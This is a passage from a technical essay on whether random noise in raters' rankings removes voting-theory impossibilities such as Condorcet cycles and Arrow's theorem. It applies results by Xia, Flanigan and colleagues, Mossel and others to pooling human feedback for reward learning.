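The other approach was to restrict the domain by assuming that only certain rankings occur. The standard example is Duncan Black's single-peaked preferences, in which everyone judges the options along one common line. Xia compares this to studying an easy special case of a hard computational problem, and the slides call it "restrictive". A little noise can break the restriction. If a short, a medium and a long response are ordered by length, single-peaked raters can submit any of the six possible rankings except the two that put the medium response last. If 40 raters all start with single-peaked rankings and α is 0.1, each has a one in thirty chance of submitting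 a forbidden ranking, so all 40 stay within the restriction only 26 per cent of the time. Otherwise, Black's theorem no longer rules out a cycle, though one need not occur.

A domain restriction forbids some rankings, while strict positivity requires every ranking to have positive probability. The two approaches therefore make incompatible assumptions about individual raters, although a smoothed analysis can start from a single-peaked profile.

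Xia thinks worst-case analysis may be the right standard for rare, high-stakes decisions such as political elections, but not for low-stakes decisions that a system makes often. Reward learning has features of both. Developers pool judgments on tens of thousands of prompts, so an occasional paradox on one prompt may matter little. But all these judgments train one reward model, and its errors can affect every user of the finished system.

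### A fixed profile and a common noise

Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas (2022), in *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited*, stay closer to Spielman and Teng. Their adversary chooses an ordinary profile, with one ranking per rater, and noise then disturbs each ranking independently. The kind and amount of noise are the same for every rater, and the noise is centred on that rater's original ranking. A parameter φ between 0 and 1 sets the amount. At 0 nothing changes, and at 1 every ranking becomes uniformly random, which is impartial culture again.

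This is a slightly restricted version of Xia's model, which allows one rater to be careful and another careless. Xia's distributions can also favour particular responses. For example, if all raters tend to overrate long answers, the analyst can build that tendency into Π. The noise in Flanigan and colleagues' model, however, treats all responses alike.

Their main example is Mallows noise, which makes large changes to a ranking less likely than small ones. Let d(R, W) be the number of pairs that the rankings R and W put in opposite orders. A rater who starts from R submits W with probability

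$$\Pr(W \mid R) = \frac{\varphi^{\,d(R, W)}}{Z}$$

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Each further swapped pair multiplies the probability by φ. With three responses, one ranking is at distance 0 from R, two are at distance 1, two at distance 2 and one at distance 3, so Z = 1 + 2φ + 2φ² + φ³. For a rater who starts from abc, this gives:

| Submitted ranking | Swapped pairs | φ = 0.1 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 |
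|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 0 | 81.9% | 38.1% | 16.7% |
| bac or acb (each) | 1 | 8.2% | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| bca or cab (each) | 2 | 0.8% | 9.5% | 16.7% |
| cba | 3 | 0.08% | 4.8% | 16.7% |

A φ of 0.5 is a lot of noise, since only 38.1 per cent of raters submit their starting ranking unchanged. Still, only 4.8 per cent reverse it completely. If random replacement left the same share of rankings intact, it would reverse 12.4 per cent of them. Flanigan and colleagues regard the Mallows pattern as more realistic, because a small shock seldom reverses someone's opinions.

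Mallows noise is more realistic, and it gives every ranking a positive probability whenever φ is above zero, but the smallest of these probabilities falls extremely fast as responses are added. With nine responses, the most that an InstructGPT contractor ranked at once, a complete reversal swaps 36 pairs, and at φ = 0.5 its probability is about one in ten trillion. A theorem that requires only that the smallest probability be positive still applies, but its conclusion may be uninformative without an enormous number of raters.

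Flanigan and colleagues also replace the ordinary notions of satisfying and violating a condition with smoothed ones. A voting rule smoothed-satisfies a condition if, for every φ above zero, the probability of a violation tends to zero as n grows, whichever profile the adversary chooses and at every noise level from φ up. It smoothed-violates the condition if there is some profile and some positive noise level such that, as the analyst copies the profile more and more times, the probability of a violation tends to one at that noise level and every lower one. A rule could do neither, for example if the worst-case probability of a violation settled at one half.

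### What the analogy keeps and what it loses

In both voting models, the adversary still chooses the raters' starting views and nature adds the noise. The adversary may correlate the starting views in any way, and only the noise has to be independent. Premise 4 rests on this requirement. Xia defends independent noise as standard practice in statistics and in the study of human choice, while Flanigan and colleagues call it a strong assumption on which their proofs and Xia's both depend.

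The noise is harder to carry over to rankings. Gaussian noise changes nearly every number in a linear program by a small amount, much as measurement error does. The smallest possible change to a ranking swaps two neighbours, so "a little noise" has to mean that changes are rare, usually involve few swaps, or both. Flanigan and colleagues point out that no single noise distribution for rankings is as well established as the Gaussian is for numbers. Spielman and Teng mention earlier work that is closer to the ranking case, in which an adversary writes the input and each bit then has some chance of flipping.

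Noise can also destroy structure that matters. Spielman and Teng acknowledge that Gaussian noise replaces every zero in a problem with a small number, and suggest a variant that leaves zeros alone. In voting, noise can similarly destroy unanimity. If 40 raters all prefer a to b and α is 0.1, the preference stays unanimous only 13 per cent of the time. The Pareto condition applies only to unanimous preferences, so noise makes it easier to satisfy by making it apply less often.

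Running time also differs from a Condorcet cycle in that it comes in degrees, and one extremely slow input can dominate an average. A cycle either exists or does not, so the expected value of S(P) is a probability. Spielman and Teng suggest a version of their measure that is closer to this, which bounds the probability that an algorithm exceeds a given running time. But the probability of a cycle does not measure its severity, because a cycle that depends on one careless rater counts as much as one in which two thirds of the raters back every step.

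S(P) also does not depend on what the raters thought before the noise was added. Xia contrasts this with ordinary statistical decision theory, where the loss can depend on the truth as well as the data. In the table for three raters, completely random rankings gave the best result, 94 per cent. A reward that matches the majorities in those rankings would usually exist, but it would contain no information about anyone's views.

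This can matter even when the noise is less extreme. In the earlier example of a large group, 60 per cent rank blue, red, green and 40 per cent rank red, green, blue. Blue kept its majority over red under random replacement at α = 0.1. Mallows noise affects the two camps unequally, because blue and red are neighbours in the larger camp's ranking and at opposite ends of the smaller camp's. At φ = 0.5, a third of the larger camp reverse their order, compared with 24 per cent of the smaller camp. The share who put blue above red falls to 49.5 per cent, and with enough raters red will almost certainly win the majority vote. The smoothed measure counts this as a success because neither the original profile nor the typical noisy one contains a cycle, even though most of the group originally preferred blue.

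## Which voting impossibilities disappear under noise and which remain

Premise 2, that Arrow-type impossibilities arise on contrived profiles, is true of only some of them. One changed ranking can break an exact tie between two responses, so noise that affects each rater independently breaks it easily. But if 3,000 raters form a Condorcet cycle with 2,000 of them supporting each step, at least 500 would have to reverse their preference on the same pair to undo it, and independent noise will hardly ever cause that.

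### Thin boundaries and solid regions

Most voting rules ignore who submitted which ranking and use only the share of raters who submitted each one. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, so six shares fully describe a profile for these rules. Treating these shares as coordinates makes each profile a point, and the profiles on which a rule breaks some condition form a region in space.

With n raters, the noisy profile typically lands within a distance proportional to 1/√n of the average of the raters' noise distributions. If each of 10,000 raters is equally likely to prefer either of two responses, the actual split typically differs from 50 per cent by about half a percentage point. Flanigan and colleagues base their results on this concentration. When the bad profiles fill a solid region, an adversary can choose a starting profile well inside it, and a little noise leaves the profile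 there. This becomes more certain as raters are added, because the noisy profile strays less. When the bad profiles lie on a thin surface, such as the one where two responses tie exactly, the likely noisy profiles spread out on both sides and nearly all of them lie off the surface.

Xia's main technical lemma reduces the question to counting equations. Describe the bad region by linear conditions on the number of raters with each ranking. Some conditions are strict inequalities, such as "more raters prefer a to b than b to a". Others are equations, such as "equally many prefer each". If k of the equations are independent, the worst-case probability of landing in the region falls at the rate

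$$n^{-k/2}$$

provided that some mixture of the allowed noise distributions meets all the conditions, or comes so close that an inequality fails only because its two sides are equal. If no mixture does, the probability falls exponentially in n. Mixtures matter because the adversary can assign different distributions to different raters, and the shares in a large profile then approach the average of those distributions. The lemma needs strictly positive and closed noise, as Xia's other results do, and the adversary may reach the stated rate only for some values of n. An exact tie, for instance, needs an even number of raters.

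### Ties and fair tie-breaking

Xia's second theorem concerns three conditions that no rule can always meet together. Anonymity means that the rule treats all raters alike, neutrality that it treats all responses alike, and resolvability that it picks a single winner. Suppose one rater prefers a to b, another prefers b to a, and the rule picks a. If the two responses exchange names, neutrality requires the rule to pick b. But the exchange only swaps the two raters' rankings, so anonymity requires it to pick a again.

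With two responses, the conflict arises only when raters split exactly in half. If each rater is equally likely to prefer either response, the probability of a tie is 0.080 with 100 raters and 0.008 with 10,000. It falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of raters, which is the rate for a conflict that requires one equation to hold, here that both responses get the same number of votes.

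With more than two responses, the rest of the profile can provide a fair way to break a tie for first place. A fair choice is impossible only when the profile is so symmetric that no response stands out from all the others. With three responses, this requires equal numbers of raters to submit abc, bca and cab, and equal numbers to submit acb, cba and bac, which gives four equations. With four responses, the least demanding symmetry swaps the responses within each of two pairs. This matches the 24 rankings in pairs that must be equally common, which gives 12 equations.

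| Event | Independent equations | Worst-case rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tie between two responses | 1 | n^(−1/2) |
| No fair single winner, m = 3 | 4 | n^(−2) |
| No fair single winner, m = 4 | 12 | n^(−6) |
| Condorcet cycle | 0 | does not fall |

The table assumes that some mixture of the allowed noise distributions is uniform. If no mixture has the required symmetry, failures of fairness vanish exponentially fast. Xia proves that some rules achieve the rates for a fair winner and that no rule can improve on them.

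Ordinary tie-breaking can violate neutrality, by picking the alphabetically first of the tied responses, or anonymity, by following one designated rater. With either method, the Borda count can still fail at the rate n^(−1/2) for n raters. Xia proposes breaking ties with the most popular ranking, ignoring any ranking that is as popular as another. With three responses, this improves the rate to n^(−3/2). For 10,000 raters, that lowers the rate from one in a hundred to one in a million, up to constant factors.

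This result is a success for smoothed analysis but a small gain for reward learning, because the impossibility comes from requiring a single winner, which reward models rarely need. Two responses can have the same reward, and training then leaves their relative odds unchanged from the starting policy.

Some ties survive small changes in the votes. In a three-way cycle, each response beats exactly one other, so the Copeland rule ties all three. Changing a few raters' rankings does not change which response beats which, so the tie remains. Flanigan and colleagues find that noise makes ties vanish under the Borda count, the Kemeny rule, plurality (which counts only first places) and minimax (which picks the response whose worst defeat is by the smallest margin), but not under Copeland.

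### Small groups who misreport or stay away

According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, when three or more responses can win, every single-winner rule except a dictatorship sometimes gives a rater a reason to misreport. A misreport can help only if it changes the winner, so the profiles where it helps lie in a thin layer around the boundaries between winners, where one rater can change the result.

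The thickness of the layer depends on how many raters act together. Suppose 10,000 raters are each equally likely to prefer either of two responses. One more rater decides the majority only if the 10,000 tie, which happens with probability 0.008. A block of ten decides it with probability 0.07, and a block of 100 with probability 0.68. A block's influence becomes large when its size is comparable to √n, the scale of the random fluctuations in the margin among n raters.

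Flanigan and colleagues prove a general version. For every rule they study, if a group grows more slowly than √n, the probability that it can change the outcome tends to zero, whichever profile the adversary chooses. In a large electorate, such a group can therefore rarely gain by misreporting or withholding its rankings. This should reassure developers who worry about one dishonest contractor, but it is less reassuring about organised groups, since one per cent of 10,000 raters is 100 people, which is already √n.

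With four or more responses, no voting rule always satisfies both the Condorcet criterion and participation. The Condorcet criterion requires that a response win whenever it beats every other in majority contests, and participation requires that no rater get a better outcome by staying away. Xia's *The Semi-Random Satisfaction of Voting Axioms* studies the two conditions separately under noise. Participation fails with probability of order 1/√n or less under a wide range of rules, including Copeland, because one absent rater can change the result only near a boundary between outcomes. The Condorcet criterion, however, can fail throughout a solid region of vote profiles. For the Borda count and similar scoring rules, if some mixture of the allowed distributions lies inside that region, the adversary can make the probability of satisfying the criterion exponentially small.

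A developer could therefore get around the joint impossibility by choosing a rule that always satisfies the Condorcet criterion, such as Copeland, and relying on noise to make participation failures rare. Standard reward learning cannot do this. Halpern and colleagues explain that, under idealised conditions, Bradley-Terry rewards follow the Borda order. The Borda count always satisfies participation but violates the Condorcet criterion.

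Xia (2023), in *Semi-random Impossibilities of Condorcet Criterion*, shows a limit on how rare noise can make failures. The result covers groups of B raters, with B at most √n, and noise whose mixtures include the uniform distribution. The adversary can make any rule either fail the Condorcet criterion or let such a group gain by abstaining, with probability at least of order B/√n. The same bound holds for gains from misreporting, and many existing rules match it. Xia says that whether this is good or bad news depends on how serious a failure is. If each failure forces a new vote that takes every rater one unit of effort, the expected extra effort with 10,000 raters is on the order of 100 units, and it keeps rising with n even though failures become rarer.

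### When noise removes majority cycles

A Condorcet cycle is defined by strict inequalities, one for each step, with no equations. The counting rule therefore allows only two outcomes, and Xia's first theorem gives the conditions for each.

The condition refers to weak cycles. In a weak cycle, each of three or more responses beats or ties the next, all the way round a loop. Suppose the set Π of allowed noise distributions is strictly positive and closed, and m is fixed. If no mixture of distributions in Π contains a weak cycle, then

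$$\inf_{(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n) \in \Pi^n} \Pr[\text{no Condorcet cycle}] = 1 - e^{-\Omega(n)}$$

which means that the probability of a cycle falls at least exponentially as raters are added, whatever the adversary does. If some mixture does contain a weak cycle, then for infinitely many n the adversary can keep the probability of a cycle above some fixed positive number. Cycles never fade slowly, as ties do.

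Ties count as steps in a cycle because noise can break them either way. Suppose that in some mixture a beats b, b beats c, and c ties with a. In a large group, the noisy majorities will almost certainly preserve the first two results. About half the time they will also put c ahead of a, which completes the cycle.

Noise removes cycles, for example, when all raters start from the ranking abc and differ only in how careful they are. If each rater has Mallows noise with φ between 0.1 and 0.9, then for each pair of alternatives, every rater is more likely than not to follow the order abc. The same is true of every mixture of their distributions, so no weak cycle exists. With 101 raters, all at φ = 0.5, the probability of a cycle is below one in a thousand. Reward learning is usually interpreted this way, with raters making independent errors about a common truth.

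Some real disagreement also creates no cycles. Suppose raters may start from either abc or bac, with the same range of noise. The majority between a and b can go either way or tie, depending on the size of the camps. But c loses to both in every mixture, so it cannot be part of a cycle. Raters can therefore disagree about which of two good answers is better without risking a cycle, as long as they agree that the third is worse.

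The guarantee that cycles disappear fails, however strong the noise is, once the adversary can start raters from any ranking and the noise treats all responses alike. A noise family is neutral if renaming the responses turns each allowed distribution into another allowed distribution. Mallows noise and random replacement are both neutral when every starting ranking is available. Averaging any distribution in such a family with all its renamed versions gives each ranking the average of all the original probabilities, so the result is uniform. As Xia points out, the mixtures of every neutral family therefore include the uniform distribution. Under that distribution every pair ties, which makes every loop a weak cycle.

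The theorem does not determine how large the fixed probability is. If every ranking of three responses is equally likely, a large group of raters produces a cycle about 8.8 per cent of the time. An adversary can make cycles slightly more likely with two opposed camps. If half the raters start from abc and half from cba, with Mallows noise at φ = 0.5, each pair is tied on average and a cycle appears about 10 per cent of the time, no matter how many raters there are. The starting profile has no cycle, and both its rankings are single-peaked, with b between a and c, so the noise creates the cycles.

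That example does depend on a contrived balance. If 100,000 raters split 51 to 49 instead, the chance of a cycle falls below one in a thousand. Someone who accepts premise 2 could fairly dismiss the example, but not a starting profile deep inside the region of cycles.

### Three camps under noise

In this example, one third of the raters start with the ranking abc, one third with bca and one third with cab, and Mallows noise then perturbs each ranking. Before the noise, two thirds of the raters prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Two calculations give the effect of the noise on the majority for a over b.

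In the camps that start from abc and cab, a stands immediately above b. A rater keeps two neighbours in order with probability 1/(1+φ). In the camp that starts from bca, b is first and a is last, so a rater puts a above b only by reversing the two ends of the ranking. That has probability

$$\frac{2\varphi^2 + \varphi^3}{(1+\varphi)(1+\varphi+\varphi^2)}$$

Averaging over the three equal camps gives the expected share of raters who prefer a to b after the noise:

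$$\frac{1}{3}\left[1 + \frac{1+2\varphi^2}{(1+\varphi)(1+\varphi+\varphi^2)}\right]$$

By symmetry, the same share supports the other two steps. The share exceeds one half exactly when (1 − φ)(1 − φ + φ²) is positive, which holds for every φ below 1. Noise therefore shrinks the average majorities but never reverses them. The table also gives approximately how many raters are needed for the cycle to occur with 99 per cent probability.

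| Mallows noise, φ | Expected share behind each step | Raters for a 99% certain cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 57.5% | 150 |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 2,700 |
| 0.8 | 50.6% | 44,000 |
| 1 | 50% | none (stays near 8.8%) |

At φ = 0.5, most raters submit a ranking other than the one they started with, but with a few thousand raters a cycle is still almost certain. Individual errors cancel out in a large group, so the small average majorities determine the result.

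Random replacement produces the same pattern. With three raters, one for each ranking, noise at α = 0.5 usually prevents a cycle. With 3,000 raters in three equal camps, average support for each step of the cycle is 65 per cent at α = 0.1 and 58 per cent at α = 0.5, and a cycle is practically certain at both noise levels. Recruiting more raters, which helps with ties, makes cycles more likely in this case.

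Flanigan and colleagues use the same three camps to prove that Condorcet's paradox persists under any kind of noise their model allows, as long as there is little enough of it. Overturning one step of the cycle requires at least a sixth of all raters to reverse their order on that pair. When noise is low, the probability of so many reversals tends to zero as the number of raters grows, so the cycle remains.

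The camps can differ in size. If raters hold only these three rankings, a cycle exists whenever every camp has less than half of the raters, as in Mishra's population, where 30, 45 and 25 per cent hold the three rankings. The example does need an imbalance between these rankings and their reversals. If equally many raters started from cba, acb and bac, every pair would tie.

### Conditions that fail on solid regions

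Cycles depend only on the raters' rankings, whereas IIA and similar conditions also depend on the voting rule. Flanigan and colleagues tested four such conditions against plurality, all other scoring rules, minimax, Kemeny and Copeland. The four were IIA, the Condorcet criterion, the majority condition and consistency. The majority condition requires that a response win if more than half the raters rank it first. Consistency requires that if separate groups of raters each choose the same winner, the combined group choose it too.

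In every case where a rule violates one of these conditions at all, it also smoothed-violates it, so from some starting profiles weak noise leaves a violation almost certain. Here are their findings for three rules that also correspond to methods of learning a reward:

| Condition | Borda count | Kemeny | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | violations remain | always met | always met |
| Condorcet criterion | violations remain | always met | always met |
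| Consistency | always met | violations remain | violations remain |
| IIA | violations remain | violations remain | violations remain |
| Single winner | violations vanish | violations vanish | violations remain |
| No small group can change the winner | violations vanish | violations vanish | violations vanish |

Pooling feedback violates consistency when two teams of raters, analysed separately, both put the same response first but their combined data puts another first. This never happens with the Borda count, but it can with Kemeny and Copeland, and noise does not prevent it. Switching from Borda to a rule that respects majorities therefore removes one set of robust failures but introduces another. Every rule in the study has robust violations of IIA.

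The colour example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues helps explain why. In a version scaled up to 5,000 raters, 2,000 rank red, green, blue and 3,000 rank blue, red, green. Red beats blue by 7,000 Borda points to 6,000 even though a majority ranks blue first, which violates both the majority condition and the Condorcet criterion.

A rater who reverses the ranking red, green, blue narrows red's lead over blue by four points, the most any one rater can do. At least 250 raters would have to do this for blue to catch up. If each rater swaps only one pair of neighbouring colours other than red and blue, closing the gap takes 1,000 raters, all changing in blue's favour. Independent noise pushes some raters towards blue and others towards red.

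Under random replacement at α = 0.1, red still leads by 900 Borda points on average, with a standard deviation of about 45. Blue's expected majority over red is 2,950 to 2,050, with a standard deviation of about 15 in each count. Both margins are so large relative to the noise that almost every noisy profile has red as the Borda winner and blue as the majority's favourite. Mallows noise at φ = 0.1 gives a similar outcome, with about 55 per cent still preferring blue to red and red about 890 points ahead.

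The violation of IIA is equally stable. When the 2,000 raters who put green second move it to last place, blue wins by 8,000 points to 7,000, so the new profile is also 1,000 points from a tie. Any profile close to the first has a matching profile close to the second in which every rater orders red and blue the same way but the winner is different. IIA therefore fails throughout a region around the example.

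Kemeny's rule at first gives the 5,000 raters the ranking blue, red, green, which the majorities support. Then 1,500 of blue's 3,000 supporters switch from blue, red, green to green, blue, red. The other 1,500 keep their ranking, and red's 2,000 supporters stay with red, green, blue. No one changes their order of red and blue. Red now beats green by 3,500 to 1,500, green beats blue by the same margin, and blue still beats red by 3,000 to 2,000. Kemeny's rule overrides the narrowest of these majorities and ranks red first.

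This second violation is less worrying than the first. Flanigan and colleagues count a profile as a counterexample to IIA if any other profile with the same preferences between the two responses would reverse the result, however unlikely that other profile is. For Kemeny, the other profile has a cycle, so the violation remains hypothetical if real raters never come near one. For the Borda count, and so for an idealised Bradley-Terry fit, neither profile has a cycle, and a different sample of raters might place green higher or lower in some rankings.

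Flanigan and colleagues suggest that robust violations may result from a rule's simplicity. An easily understood rule tends to treat similar profiles similarly, so if it fails on one profile, it probably fails on similar ones too. A rule designed to fail only on isolated profiles might be hard to explain. Their results concern IIA alone. Arrow's theorem combines IIA with other conditions, and noise affects it differently.

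### How often raters start in a bad region

Optimists can reasonably reply that all these negative results let an adversary choose the starting profile, and a single bad choice is enough. Real raters do not arrange themselves into three matching camps to defeat a voting rule. Optimists can also point out that a profile well inside a solid region without cycles will stay there under noise.

With three responses, if every combination of shares for the six possible rankings is equally likely, one combination in sixteen produces a majority cycle. That is too many for all of them to be contrived cases. The figure does not predict how often cycles occur in practice, because there is no reason to think that real populations are spread evenly over these combinations.

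In the paper on the Condorcet criterion and participation, Xia checked both conditions on 315 profiles of actual votes from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. The Condorcet criterion held in 99.7 per cent of them under instant runoff, 96.8 per cent under plurality, 92.4 per cent under the Borda count and only 74.2 per cent under veto, which elects the option with the fewest last places. Participation held in at least 99.4 per cent under every rule tested. These figures support the optimists, since even a rule with robust failures usually did what the majority wanted. They also fit the geometry, because participation, whose violations are thin, failed noticeably less often than the Condorcet criterion, whose violations are solid.

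The Borda count passed over a Condorcet winner in 7.6 per cent of the elections, which would matter if the same rate held for feedback on tens of thousands of prompts. It may not hold, because people ranking options in an election are doing something different from contractors comparing chatbot answers. In any case, this reply gives up premise 2, that a little noise removes the impossibilities wherever raters start. The optimists now need a different claim, that raters usually start outside the regions where cycles and other robust failures occur. No theorem about noise can establish that, because every such theorem takes the starting profiles as given.

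## Arrow's theorem itself under noise

The robust failures described so far belong to particular voting rules, whereas Arrow's theorem covers every rule. The phrase "smoothed analysis of Arrow" therefore suggests a proof of whether noise lets some rule escape the theorem, but very little work of that kind exists. Xia's 2020 paper lists Arrow's theorem among topics for future work, and the only escape it offers is majority rule, in the cases where noise makes cycles vanish. Flanigan and colleagues gave the first smoothed analysis of the theorem itself. They found that noise removes the impossibility, but for a reason that doesn't help with pooling feedback.

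### A rule that copies one rater

Flanigan and colleagues study rules that choose a single winner. They require a rule to satisfy IIA and unanimity and not to be a dictatorship. Unanimity, a weak form of the Pareto condition, means that a response every rater ranks first must win. In a dictatorship, the same rater's first choice wins on every profile.

Their rule picks rater 1's first choice on every profile except one, and that exception makes it non-dictatorial under Arrow's definition.

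Suppose that in the exceptional profile rater 1 submits abc, at least one other rater does not rank a first, and the rule picks b. The rule then satisfies unanimity in every profile. The raters do not share a first choice in the exceptional profile, and in every other profile the rule picks rater 1's first choice, which is the shared one whenever all raters have the same first choice.

IIA also fails on any other profile in which a wins and every rater orders a and b as in the exceptional profile. The raters could move to the exceptional profile without changing any preference between a and b, and b would then win. But noise makes such profiles rare. Under random replacement at α = 0.1, each rater has at most a 95 per cent chance of ending up with a given order of a and b. The chance that all the raters' orders match those in the exceptional profile is therefore at most 13 per cent with 40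 raters and about one in a billion with 400, even if the adversary starts from that profile.

A developer who pooled feedback this way would train on only one contractor's rankings. The trick works because smoothed analysis allows rare violations of IIA and unanimity, while Arrow's non-dictatorship condition requires only one case, however rare, in which the pooled ranking departs from that contractor's.

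### Local non-dictatorship and an open question

Flanigan and colleagues therefore propose a stronger condition, local non-dictatorship, which applies to each profile separately. It holds at a profile if, for every rater, changing that rater's ranking alone can produce a profile where the response the rater now ranks first does not win.

The copying rule fails this test at almost every profile. Whichever response rater 1 ranks first wins, unless changing rater 1's ranking produces the exceptional profile. With three responses, such a change is possible from only five of the 6ⁿ profiles.

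Local non-dictatorship implies ordinary non-dictatorship, so by Arrow's theorem no rule can satisfy IIA, unanimity and local non-dictatorship on every profile. Flanigan and colleagues leave open whether noise can resolve this stronger impossibility, and nobody appears to have published an answer since.

Taken literally, though, the question has an answer as trivial as the first one, because a rule that always picks a passes all three tests under noise without using any rater's ranking. It satisfies IIA because the winner never changes. It has no local dictator because any rater can rank b first without making b win. It violates unanimity only when all raters rank the same other response first. If everyone starts with b first and α is 0.1, the probability of this is 6 per cent with 40 raters and about one in a trillion with 400.

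Requiring the Pareto condition to hold without exception would not help much. Filmus (2026), in *Classification aggregation*, gives an example from a related problem that carries over to rankings. The rule ranks three responses in the order a, b, c by default and reverses a pair only when every rater prefers the reverse. It satisfies IIA and the Pareto condition exactly and has no dictator, but it sometimes returns a loop instead of a ranking, for instance when all raters prefer c to a but disagree about the other two pairs. Under independent noise, such loops become vanishingly rare as raters are added.

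A more useful version of the question would also exclude rules whose outcome is nearly fixed in advance, as an older line of research does.

### Loops under uniformly random rankings

That research requires IIA to hold exactly and measures how often the outcome is not a ranking. Arrow's theorem guarantees only that this happens on at least one profile. With three responses and 40 raters, each profile has a probability of about one in 10³¹ under impartial culture. If a rule failed that rarely, Arrow's theorem would arguably not matter in practice. Mossel set out to answer this argument in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (2009), following an earlier result by Gil Kalai.

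With three responses, IIA splits a rule into three separate decisions: a against b, b against c, and c against a. Let f, g and h be the three verdicts, each equal to +1 if the first response named wins and −1 if it loses. The outcome is a loop when all three are equal. The quantity (1 + fg + gh + hf)/4 is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise, so

$$\Pr(\text{loop}) = \tfrac{1}{4}\big(1 + \mathbb{E}[fg] + \mathbb{E}[gh] + \mathbb{E}[hf]\big)$$

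where 𝔼 is the average over random profiles. For a single rater with a uniformly random ranking, each of the three averages is −1/3, because four of the six rankings give opposite answers to any two of these questions. The averages then add up to −1, and a dictatorship never produces a loop. Majority voting in a large group weakens each average to about −0.216, which gives the 8.8 per cent chance of a cycle under impartial culture.

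Kalai's 2002 theorem is about balanced rules, under which each response in a pair wins half the time. For these rules, none of the averages can fall below −1/3, and all three equal −1/3 only if the verdicts always copy one rater's ranking or always reverse it. Kalai proved that this holds approximately. If the probability of a loop is below ε, the verdicts match one of these two cases on all but a share Kε of profiles, where the constant K does not depend on the number of raters.

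Mossel removed the assumption of balance and allowed any number of responses, which admits more rules that never produce a loop. Filmus (2025), in *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity*, restates Mossel's list for three responses: the rule copies one rater, reverses one rater, or settles two pairs in advance so that one response always comes first or always comes last. With more responses, the rule can also divide them into blocks and always rank the blocks in the same order. Each block of three or more then has one rater whose ranking the rule copies or reverses, and any method can decide a block of two. We call all these rules degenerate.

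Keller (2010), in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, found how closely a rule must resemble a degenerate one. There is an absolute constant C such that, for any number of raters n and any number of responses m ≥ 3, if a rule satisfies IIA and its outcome fails to be transitive with probability at most

$$\delta(\varepsilon) = C\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{m^2}\right)^3$$

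under impartial culture, then it agrees with some degenerate rule on all but a share ε of profiles. Mossel's bound had been exp(−C/ε²¹), which is far smaller when ε is small. Keller showed that the cube is the right power, up to logarithmic factors.

The formula does not depend on n, the number of raters. If a rule for three responses differs from every degenerate rule on more than a tenth of profiles, its chance of a loop is more than C × 0.0000014, whether there are ten raters or ten million. Unlike the probability of an exact tie, this chance cannot fall towards zero as raters are added.

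Keller calls the value of C that the proof gives extremely low and probably far from the best possible, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out that loops are too rare to matter. Mossel cites a related result that majority voting has the lowest probability of a loop among balanced rules under which no single rater has much influence. With three responses and a large group, such rules therefore produce a loop at least about 8.8 per cent of the time under impartial culture. A rule that does appreciably better on these random rankings must be unbalanced or give some rater special influence.

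### Other distributions and other kinds of judgment

The theorem does not depend on impartial culture, which describes real raters poorly. *On reverse hypercontractivity* (Mossel, Oleszkiewicz and Sen, 2011) extended the theorem to any distribution that gives every ranking a positive probability, provided that all raters draw independently from the same distribution. The bound on loops then depends on the distribution as well as on ε, but still not on n. The extension applies when a developer recruits raters at random from a population, even one with opposed camps and noisy rankings, because each recruit's ranking is a draw from the same overall mixture.

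This is consistent with Xia's result that majority cycles vanish when, for example, all raters start from abc and make independent errors. Majority rule then returns abc almost every time, so under that distribution it nearly coincides with the degenerate rule that always returns abc. Similarly, if raters start from either abc or bac, majority rule nearly always puts c last, and a rule that always puts c last is also on Mossel's list. Being close to a degenerate rule under one distribution is not always a defect. In the first example, majority rule returns abc only because the raters agree on it, and would return something else if they changed their minds.

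Koehler and Mossel (2020), in *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem*, dropped the assumption that raters rank independently. In their main model, raters tend to agree with the rest of the group, and a parameter β sets how strongly. Each rater alone is still equally likely to submit any of the six rankings. When β is below 3/4, every rule that satisfies IIA and is not close to a degenerate one keeps a positive probability of a cycle, however large the group. For majority rule, their formula gives a cycle probability of 8.8 per cent at β = 0 and 3.9 per cent at β = 0.5. This probability reaches zero at β = 3/4, and above that, cycles become exponentially rare as raters are added.

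Correlation between raters can therefore make majority rule work where it fails under independent noise. But in this model chance alone determines which ranking the group settles on, so the consensus may be a poor guide to the quality of the responses. The correlation also has to extend across the whole group. In a second model, where each rater is influenced by only one partner, the impossibility persists at every fixed β.

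*Approximate polymorphisms of predicates* (Alekseev and Filmus, 2025) extends the theorem beyond rankings to any problem in which raters answer a list of yes-or-no questions, certain combinations of answers are inconsistent, and a rule pools the answers to each question separately. Arrow's theorem is the case in which each question asks which of two responses is better and the inconsistent combinations are loops. Alekseev and Filmus prove that a rule whose pooled answers are almost always consistent must be close to one whose answers are always consistent. The 2025 paper by Filmus helps identify the always-consistent rules. It proves that checking the case of two raters is enough to tell whether a problem allows only trivial ones, and it comes with a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

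In 2026, Filmus proved a similar theorem for raters who sort objects into categories and must use every category. If a rule pools their opinions one object at a time and almost never leaves a category empty, then it either nearly copies one rater, up to a relabelling of the categories, or almost always puts some particular object in the same category. These results cover many more kinds of feedback, but they still assume that all raters draw their answers independently from one distribution, so they don't cover cases where an adversary chooses each rater's starting point.

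In *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025) use "quantitative" to mean how badly a rule violates a condition on a given profile, rather than how often violations occur. To score IIA, they remove each response in turn and measure how much the order of the others changes. A score of 1 means no change, and 0 means a complete reversal every time. Their second score is based on the pair of responses on which the fewest raters agree with the outcome. It is 1 if at least half agree, and otherwise it is the share who agree divided by the share who disagree.

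In the example of the five raters who ranked red, green and blue, the Borda count returns the order red, blue, green. Removing green reverses the order of red and blue, but removing red or blue leaves the order of the other two unchanged, so the IIA score is 2/3. Of the raters, 40 per cent rank red above blue and 60 per cent rank blue above red, so the second score is 40/60, also 2/3.

Sana and colleagues prove that a rule with a perfect IIA score and a second score above zero on every profile must be a dictatorship, which recovers Arrow's theorem. They also score five rules on 1,070 Scottish local elections, where the Borda count consistently does best on both measures. This is mildly reassuring for Bradley-Terry rewards, given their link to the Borda count. However, they do not compare the Borda count with any rule that meets the Condorcet criterion.

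### From random rankings to a chosen starting profile

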